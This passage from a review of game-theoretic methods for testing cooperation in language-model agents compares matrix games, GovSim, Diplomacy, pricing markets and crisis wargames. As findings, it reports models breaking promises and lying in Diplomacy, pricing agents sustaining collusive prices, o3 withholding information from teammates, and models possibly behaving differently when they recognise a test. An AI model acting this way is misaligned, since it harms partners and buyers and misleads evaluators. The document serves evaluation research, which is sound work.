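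The plain common-pool game and the public goods game are the most similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the common-pool game, taking a token gains a player 0.7 overall but leaves the group as a whole worse off. In the public goods game, a player who gives a token to the group gets back only 0.4. Models that took less from the common pool wrote more accurate but lower-quality reports, while models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate but higher-quality ones. So these results don't show that a generally cooperative model makes a better team.

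The two largest effects on quality are also hard to interpret separately, because the two common-pool games measure nearly the same behaviour. A model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other, so the effects mostly cancel. A model one standard deviation higher on both would score only 0.13 higher on quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model's response to the threat of penalties is what matters.

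Even O-Ring doesn't clearly measure cooperation. Players pay for what they withdraw, and the quality of each member's work multiplies, so one careless member can ruin the group's output. If all ten players withdraw 5 units, each group produces 23 and misses the target of 50. If they all withdraw 6, each group produces 54 and every player earns 14. If they all withdraw 10, they still meet the target but earn only 10 each. Withdrawing more helps the group up to about 6 units each and wastes resources beyond that. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models that invest in team production write better reports. The negative effects support this only if the models differed mainly in how far above 6 they withdrew.

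The reported intervals are probably too narrow. Each model has one disposition per game, so the evidence about the games comes from comparing 41 models, and the equation already contains 11 characteristics of each model. It has no separate term for anything else that makes one model's teams better than another's, so it treats the 3,473 combinations as independent evidence. The researchers checked whether the team results were distorting their estimates of the dispositions by estimating them again from the games alone. Every effect kept its sign, though three changed in whether the interval excluded zero. Both analyses describe how well the equation fits these 41 models, but a tester would want to know how well it predicts the results of a new one.

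When the researchers told agents to think about what the others were thinking, play in the games moved closer to the best joint outcome. The same instruction had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of the reports and raised completeness by only 0.023. A developer could therefore make a model more cooperative in games and see little improvement in its teamwork.

More fundamentally, the study doesn't test conflicts between rival owners. All the teams want a good report, and in each run they use the same model, so nobody gains at another owner's expense. The games are also much more complex than a two-by-two matrix game, with ten players, a range of actions and several rounds. Still, a full set of games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one team run. Games that predicted behaviour towards rivals even modestly well would be a quick way to decide which models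 to test further.

### Sensitivity to wording

Critics of game-based tests object that a model's choice often depends on details with no strategic meaning. One such detail is the order of the options. In GT-HarmBench's Coordination games with visible payoffs, models chose matching options 85 per cent of the time, but randomising the order lowered this rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69 to 52 per cent, barely better than chance, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 3 to 6 points. Picking the first option is sensible if both players see the same list, but two companies are unlikely to give their agents identical lists.

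Results also depend on how a tester collects answers. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave small models 121 two-by-two games that visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B only for the letter of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. When they led it through steps of reasoning and filtered its answers for logical errors, its choices closely resembled the visitors'. The second method may have removed noise, but it also changed the prompt and discarded some answers, so it is hard to say which pattern is the model's own.

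Recording errors are another problem. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the models' raw responses to correct its own first release. It singles out reasoning models, which can reach their output limit before answering. A tester who doesn't check for this could mistake a missing answer for a move.

Models also seem to ignore some changes they should ignore. Kumar and colleagues reworded their prompts and found almost no difference in average play, although opposite shifts in individual models could have cancelled out. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a Prisoner's Dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the game the same, made no qualitative difference. Changing the incentives by increasing what a cooperator gives the other player did make Gemini, DeepSeek,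 Gemma and Claude more willing to cooperate, but it didn't affect GPT.

Even a stable score may not apply to a model's successor. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, finds that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* recommends continuous retesting because its scores don't rise or fall steadily from one version to the next.

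### Games the models already know

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models remember the answers to textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of working them out, and so don't deviate from theory in the ways people do. The high rate of defection in GT-HarmBench's payoff-only games fits this argument, but models would also defect if they calculated the answer, so the result doesn't show which they did. An older study that Teo cites doesn't fit the argument well, because GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people.

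Altered games are more informative because the answer a model remembers may now be wrong. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had models play 16 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then changed either the names of the actions or the payoffs. When they used action names from Stag Hunt but kept the payoffs, stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent. When they kept the names but used Stag Hunt payoffs, many models moved towards mutual cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often stayed too cautious. The new names come from another famous game, so a stricter test would use words that no textbook associates with a strategy.

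Rock-paper-scissors gave clearer signs that models were playing from memory. The textbook solution is to pick each option a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when rock meets paper. At the new equilibrium, a player picks scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two 20 per cent each. Against that mix, paper wins 3 points 20 per cent of the time and loses 1 point 60 per cent of the time, so it breaks even, as do the other two options. Many models still picked each option about a third of the time. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models may recalculate more reliably.

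A game can still be recognizable when it is presented as a story. In one GT-HarmBench scenario, two hospitals have to choose the same standard without talking to each other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reasoning begins by calling this "a classic coordination game scenario".

### Unable or unwilling to cooperate

A cooperation score means little if the model can't tell which action is cooperative. Some of the small models in Kumar and colleagues' study chose numbers close to 10 in three different games, which looks greedy in the common-pool game, cooperative in Weakest Link and wasteful in Collective Risk.

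This objection is now much weaker for two-by-two games. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash identified the equilibrium in 87 to 88 per cent of GT-HarmBench's scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in the recent literature are surprisingly poor at games that require coordination, but adds that newer reasoning models make this finding less clear-cut.

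In richer tasks, it is harder to separate a lack of skill from a lack of willingness. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a task in which ten instances of the same model hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to finish their jobs. They lose nothing by sending copies, and their instructions tell them to maximise the group's revenue. Over 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many jobs as a program that played perfectly, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent.

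The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95 per cent when a program answered every request, so it could ask for information and finish jobs. It reached 15 per cent when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information, which is probably part of the explanation. But o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the program made its requests, even though a reliable supply of requests should have made helping easier. The extra messages may have confused it.

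### Simple games and richer tasks

GPT-5 Mini chose the best action in all of GT-HarmBench's simple No Conflict games. In Yadav and colleagues' richer task, it reached only 39 per cent of perfect play and answered fewer than half of the requests.

This comparison is imperfect because a player in No Conflict gains by choosing the best action, while an agent in the sharing task earns the same whether or not it shares information. A two-by-two version of the sharing task would have R = T and P = S, with R above P, and none of the six canonical games has this structure. GPT-5 Mini may therefore have failed because it had no reward for helping, rather than because the task had more agents and rounds. A tester could check this by giving it the two-by-two version.

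*CoopEval* compares the same models with and without repeated play, and its results support the objection that one-shot games are too simple to predict how models behave in longer interactions. *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that studies of strategic behaviour typically use models without the tools or added reasoning that many deployed agents have.

Defenders of simple games can reply that failures in complicated tasks are harder to explain, as o3-mini's odd result illustrates. Partly for this reason, some researchers prefer to test individual properties of an agent, such as whether it keeps its commitments.

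### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Cobben and colleagues found little sign of this in GT-HarmBench. The model they used to check the reasoning samples flagged only 0.34 per cent of them, mostly from Prisoner's Dilemmas.

But the checking model looked for cases where a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass. It would not count a model that recognised the test but behaved as before, so the low figure is weak evidence that models take the stories for real situations.

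A model might also treat a payoff table as a puzzle, where defecting hurts nobody, and a story as a question about ethics. Both answers could be sincere and still differ from what the model does when handling a customer's money. A tester could check for this difference by giving the same model a decision from a deployed agent's records as a test and comparing the two choices.

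## Test formats that keep more of the conflict

In a matrix game, the tester decides in advance who the parties are, what they can do and what they want. A tester can instead build a simulation with many parties, a range of actions and repeated dealings, let agents act in it, and estimate the payoff table from the results. The payoffs then come from the simulation rather than the tester's guesses, but the simulation can still be a poor copy of the real conflict.

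### Estimating the table from play

Researchers call this method empirical game-theoretic analysis. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to work in the early 2000s on supply chains and online markets that were too complicated to write down as a table. It has five steps:

1. Build a simulator that takes a strategy for each player, plays out the situation and reports each player's result.
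2. Choose a few strategies. A strategy here is a complete way of playing, such as a bidding rule or a trained program.
3. Run each combination of strategies many times and average the results.
4. Put the averages in a table and look for equilibria, as in any matrix game.
5. Search for a new strategy that does better against an equilibrium. If there is one, add it and return to step 3.

Wellman and colleagues describe three bidders competing for three identical items, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays their own bid. Bidders know what the items are worth to themselves but not what they are worth to the others. Under each strategy, a bidder offers a fixed share (30, 50 or 70 per cent) of what the next item would add to the value of their holdings. The table shows a bidder's average profit over 10,000 simulations of each combination of strategies.

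| The other two bid | Bidding 30% | Bidding 50% | Bidding 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The only equilibrium is for everybody to bid 30 per cent. With five bidders, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a bidder whose rivals all bid 30 per cent earns 37.6 by matching them and 39.2 by bidding 50 per cent.

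The averages already include the effects of hidden valuations and of what bidders learn from one sale to the next. A small table can therefore summarise a long conflict with private information, but only for the strategies the researcher included in it.

The number of simulations grows quickly with the number of players and strategies. If the players are interchangeable, three players with three strategies each have ten distinct combinations, while ten players with ten strategies each have 92,378. Researchers often simulate only some of these combinations. To check a proposed equilibrium in which nobody randomises, they need only the payoffs at that combination and at those where one player switches strategy.

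### How many runs are enough

In the auction table, a bidder whose rivals both bid 50 per cent earns 36.9 by bidding 30 per cent and 36.8 by bidding 50. If bidding 50 actually earned more, everybody bidding 50 per cent would be a second equilibrium. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an average is one hundredth of the standard deviation of single results. If that standard deviation is 10 or more, the gap of 0.1 could easily be chance.

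A spurious equilibrium is one that appears in the estimated table but not in the true game. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and found many spurious equilibria with 100 runs per combination, and steadily fewer with 200, 500 and 1,000 runs.

Statisticians can guarantee that every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, except with probability δ, if the number of runs per combination is at least

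**m = c² ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).**

Here c is the range of possible results and k is the number of payoffs to estimate. If a tester is estimating T, R, P and S for a pricing game in which results vary over 40 points, keeping the error to at most 2 points, with a 5 per cent risk of exceeding that, requires about 1,000 runs per combination. Halving the error requires four times as many. If T is really 40 and R is 36, errors slightly above 2 points could reverse their order and make a Prisoner's Dilemma look like a Stag Hunt.

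The formula is cautious because it assumes that results vary as much as their range allows. In one small auction game with 20 runs per combination, a related formula guaranteed only that the errors were below about 5.6, but a player could gain just 0.01 in the true game by leaving the estimated equilibrium. Researchers can estimate the error more realistically by repeatedly resampling the results they already have.

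### Strategies missing from the table

More runs don't fix a table that leaves out an important strategy. An equilibrium of an estimated table means only that no player gains by switching to another strategy in the table.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) give an example with pricing programs in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They first built a table of strategies that all used one learning method, which favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. The equilibria consisted of strategies that tended to keep prices high. They then added a Q-learning program, which keeps running estimates of how well each price earns. This program started from random estimates and did badly against most other Q-learning strategies, but it became part of the new table's equilibrium.

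Researchers can automate step 5 by training a new program against the current equilibrium, though the search may miss some strategies. For language models, any change to the prompt could create a new strategy. Tewolde and colleagues estimated tables in which each player chooses a model to play on its behalf, but a real owner could also rewrite the model's instructions.

### Two conflicts with the same table

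Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* to show what even an accurate table can leave out. They studied games in which programs cooperate or defect through their behavior over hundreds of steps, and have to learn how to do either.

In Gathering, two programs move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back after a while. Each can fire a beam, and a program hit twice is removed from the game for a time. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other program leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby.

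Leibo and colleagues built the table for Gathering by training peaceful programs where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones where apples were scarce. They then paired the programs in each combination and averaged their rewards. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

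A modeller could therefore reduce either game to a Prisoner's Dilemma. But when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, they defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Defecting is harder in Gathering because it means hitting a moving rival rather than just picking apples, and cooperating is harder in Wolfpack because it means hunting together rather than alone. T, R, P and S don't include how hard an action is to carry out, so a modeller can't use the table to predict the effect of making agents more capable.

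Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in both Gathering and Wolfpack, programs that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. Leibo and colleagues suggest this happens in Gathering because the benefit of shooting a rival comes only later. These programs learned by trial and error and didn't reason about how the other player would respond, so a language model might behave differently.

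One weakness of the method is that the researchers had to decide which programs counted as cooperators and which as defectors, although aggression is a matter of degree. A moderately aggressive program may fit neither group and so be missing from the table.

Later environments, such as the *SocialJax* (2025) suite, added players and other resources. *SocialJax* compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes, much as Schelling did. In Cleanup, a popular game, apples grow only while someone keeps the river clean. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which language models write the programs that play. An agent loses 1 point for cleaning and gains 1 for each apple. It can also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

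In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models choose each action themselves and keep notes on what they learn, but they can't talk to one another. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in scenarios where the parties' interests partly conflict.

### Diplomacy and other negotiation games

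Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe. They negotiate, often in private, and then all submit their orders at the same time. Players need allies to advance, but the rules let them break their promises.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the Diplomacy board in text so that ordinary language models can play. In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The players exchanged three rounds of messages before they moved.

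The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
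| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

All four models broke promises to help much more often than promises to stay out of the way. Someone deploying such an agent would want to know this, but a matrix game would not show it because the game has no promises and only one action called "defect".

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that most limited their freedom. But a model can often keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while supporting another player's army requires a correctly written order. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. The checker counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals may have been mistakes. The checking was also imperfect, as agreement between judges on a sample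 of 50 messages had a kappa of 0.5.

When players couldn't exchange messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 on a measure that rewards survival, territory and early victory (p = 0.021). With messages, the gap was 0.65 points (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. With so few games, the two gaps could differ by chance, but a test without messages couldn't have shown even a possible effect of communication.

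Results in rich environments also depend on the wording of the prompt. Devstral-Small won nine of ten Diplomacy games as France under strongly aggressive instructions and three of ten under the original prompt. A tester who reports a model's conduct in Diplomacy therefore has to report the prompt too, as in a matrix game.

Testing one model over 20 games cost between $15 and $250. To spend less, the researchers saved a single moment from a game and replayed it up to 120 times under different conditions, which took about one eightieth of the computation of full games. In one replay, every other power was hostile to Turkey, and the researchers compared ways of winning those powers over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to fairness. Replays give researchers much of the control they have in a simple game, but can't show whether a lie damages trust ten turns later.

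Other negotiation games focus more on the terms of an agreement, the phase of bargaining that Fearon thought two-by-two games leave out. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes tests in which several parties must settle several issues at once, and a game of 50 to 60 turns that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing. These tests can become too easy. In a replication, *Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), DeepSeek models reached agreement among five or six parties almost every time in the basic game. When every strong model reaches a deal, the score can't distinguish between them, although the terms of the deals might.

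### Shared resources

In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units, and each agent privately chooses how many to take. What is left then doubles, up to 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds. In the original version, the agents learn what everyone took and discuss it before the next round.

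If five agents each take 10 units from a lake of 100, the remaining 50 double before the next round. If one agent takes 12 every round while the others stay at 10, the stock before each harvest is 100, 96, 88, 72 and 40, so the lake runs out in the fifth round. A two-action table with "restraint" and "greed" would probably leave out such a small excess, which an agent could cause through bad arithmetic.

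Piatti and colleagues found that no model they tested kept the resource going in more than 54 per cent of runs. Later work has changed the rules to find out what helps or hurts. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything that remains, an inequality that symmetric games exclude.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents change the rules. In each round they choose how many fish to catch, discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can punish large catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. In one version, the lake has just enough fish to support all five agents. In a harsher one, fishing alone can't support them all.

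The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them. They had already thought of a solution, so the obstacle was the vote. A matrix game with "cooperate" and "defect" can't separate proposing a rule from accepting it. It is also unclear whether the agents failed a test of cooperation, because a developer may want them to refuse to sacrifice a member. The researchers could also steer the agents' willingness to make such sacrifices, so the result depends partly on instructions.

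### Simulated markets

Luo and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini as a pricing agent, giving it different histories of earlier play and different advice. They chose six of the resulting versions for their table. Each pair competed 40 times from random starting prices, and the researchers compared profits after 50 rounds.

For two of the six versions, it was an equilibrium for both sellers to use that version. One was given a history of play against Tit-for-Tat and a prompt with advice to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other was given a history of play against a Q-learning program that reliably kept prices high, and no advice. When both sellers used one of these two versions, whether the same one or not, they earned close to the maximum joint profit. The version with no history mostly charged the competitive price.

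The version trained on Tit-for-Tat also kept trying high prices after long price wars and got some rivals to return to them. The other successful version quickly gave up on high prices when a rival undercut it, and it earned less against the same rivals. A single round wouldn't show whether a price war ends. It also wouldn't show how earlier dealings with someone else changed the model's prices even though the market stayed the same.

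Unequal costs also mattered. When Q-learning sellers each had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium raised profits about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. When one seller's cost was only 0.8, high prices did not last, because that seller had more to gain by undercutting. An earlier study found high prices even with more unequal costs, but both of its sellers used the same settings. Luo and colleagues suggest that letting sellers choose their strategies removes much of the collusion in markets with unequal costs.

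Making the test richer in one respect meant simplifying it in others. To save money, Luo and colleagues gave the language models four prices to choose from, compared with 15 for most of the other programs. The 50 rounds would cover about half a day if sellers changed prices every 15 minutes. They also could not reproduce an earlier finding that language models collude without any history, because the models from that study were no longer available and the newer ones mostly competed.

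### Crisis wargames

In a crisis wargame, players act for governments during an emergency and choose from actions ranging in severity from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack. The format keeps the moves and countermoves that Wagner considered essential to crises. The designer can also give each side a different account of events, as in a hypergame.

The ladder lets a tester observe gradual escalation. Suppose two agents each respond one step above the other's last move. Neither chooses a sudden attack, but they still reach the top. If the same agents could choose only between "restraint" and "attack", both might choose restraint, and the tester would conclude that they were safe.

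Results from a simulated nuclear crisis are harder to interpret than those from a simulated market, where researchers can compare prices with real ones. There have been few real nuclear crises, and an agent may escalate because the scenario reads like a thriller. A tester can still compare versions of the same crisis, for example with and without a direct line between the leaders. The difference in escalation between versions is more informative than the overall rate, which depends on how the designer wrote the story.

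### Willingness and skill

The main objection to complex tests is that they don't separate willingness to cooperate from general ability. A model that empties a lake may be unwilling to cooperate, or it may have misjudged how fast the fish grow back. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* attributes most failures in GovSim to an inability to reason about long-term consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) also reports that larger closed models sustained the resource more often.

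Diplomacy shows a similar pattern. Models' scores in the game had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The score also measures success rather than cooperation, so we would expect some relationship with ability. Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between model size and broken promises, but four models are too few to rule one out.

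A company that loses money because its purchasing agent misread an offer is no better off than if the agent had been hostile. A tester who only wants to forecast the outcome can therefore measure skill and willingness to cooperate together, provided the simulation resembles the deployment closely enough. But a developer who wants to fix the problem has to separate them. If an agent overfishes a lake because it misjudged the stock, better arithmetic might save the lake, but it might only help a greedy agent take more fish.

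In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, greater capacity led to more cooperation in Wolfpack but more conflict in Gathering, so testers cannot assume that failures will disappear as models improve.

Several controls help identify what caused a result. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same model for every member of a GovSim group, so differences in ability can't explain who leads or exploits whom. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates whether a group could have preserved its resource, which distinguishes an impossible task from a failure to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues replaced half of an exchange with a program to see which half went wrong, but o3-mini's results show that the replacement can itself confuse a model.

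### Testing one property at a time

Some cooperative AI researchers would rather test particular properties of agents than whole scenarios. For example, they would test whether an agent keeps its commitments, recognises an untrustworthy partner, makes threats or looks for a deal that benefits both sides. This approach requires evidence of how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and of how far a given agent has it.

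Suppose a tester wants to know whether a pricing agent keeps its commitments. In an invented market, the agent first promises to charge 6. In the control version, no other price would earn more. In the test version, charging 4.5 would raise its profit from 36 to 40.5. If the agent keeps its promise 95 per cent of the time in the control and 60 per cent in the test, the temptation explains the drop of 35 points. Forgetfulness and mistakes explain at most the 5 per cent of promises it also breaks in the control. The tester can repeat the test with other gains, stories and partners to see whether the result is stable.

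A property can also be an ability, such as understanding a rival's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents submit programs that their rivals can read before play begins. An agent can therefore make a credible commitment, such as "cooperate only if the other program does", but the commitment works only if the rival understands it. To test this understanding, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

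The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time with the original code and 84.2 per cent after the researchers scrambled all the names in it. It therefore relied mostly on the logic rather than on familiar labels such as "Tit-for-Tat". The measurement is fairly clean, but it doesn't show whether the model would honour its own commitments.

Testing properties separately makes their interactions easy to miss. An agent that has never broken a promise could be a reliable partner or one that never makes promises. An agent that always keeps its word might also be easy to exploit if it can't recognise a dishonest rival. The list of properties may be incomplete, and some are hard to define precisely.

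Simulations can help check for these gaps. A tester could measure several properties of the agents, use them to predict which agents will reach an agreement in a negotiation game, and then run the game. If the predictions fail, the tester has probably missed a property or misunderstood how the properties combine. This is a narrower use of simulation than certifying that an agent is cooperative.

Adding the features of one real setting to a laboratory game improved predictions of people's behaviour, but only some of those features helped. A tester choosing among the formats below therefore needs to know which features matter in the intended deployment. The ratings for control are rough judgements.

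| | Matrix game | Gathering and its successors | Diplomacy | GovSim and its successors | Pricing market | Crisis wargame | Single-property test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | Usually two | Two or more | Seven | Often three to five | Two in Luo and colleagues' study | Two or more governments | Usually an agent and a partner |
| **Actions** | Short list | Movement, beams, cleaning | Orders for every unit | Any catch; sometimes laws | 4 or 15 prices | Ladder of steps | Those that bear on the property |
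| **Repetition** | None | Hundreds of steps | Many turns | Up to 12 rounds | 50 to 10,000 rounds | Several moves | Optional |
| **Private information** | None | Limited view of the grid | Plans and private messages | Intentions | Costs | Optional | Optional |
| **Communication** | None | Usually none | Free messages | Usually free discussion | Through prices only | Optional | Optional |
| **Bargaining over terms** | None | None | Alliances and territory | Catches and laws | None | Possible | Possible |
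| **Control** | High | Fairly high | Low, but higher in replays | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| **Repeatability** | Cheap | Cheap once agents are trained | $15 to $250 per model for 20 games | Needs many group runs | Costly with language models | Needs many runs per scenario | Cheap |
| **Difficulty of interpretation** | Choice is clear, but may not carry over | Tester has to define defection | Betrayal can look like a mistake | Greed can look like bad arithmetic | Profits don't show harm to buyers | Few real cases to compare | Properties may interact |
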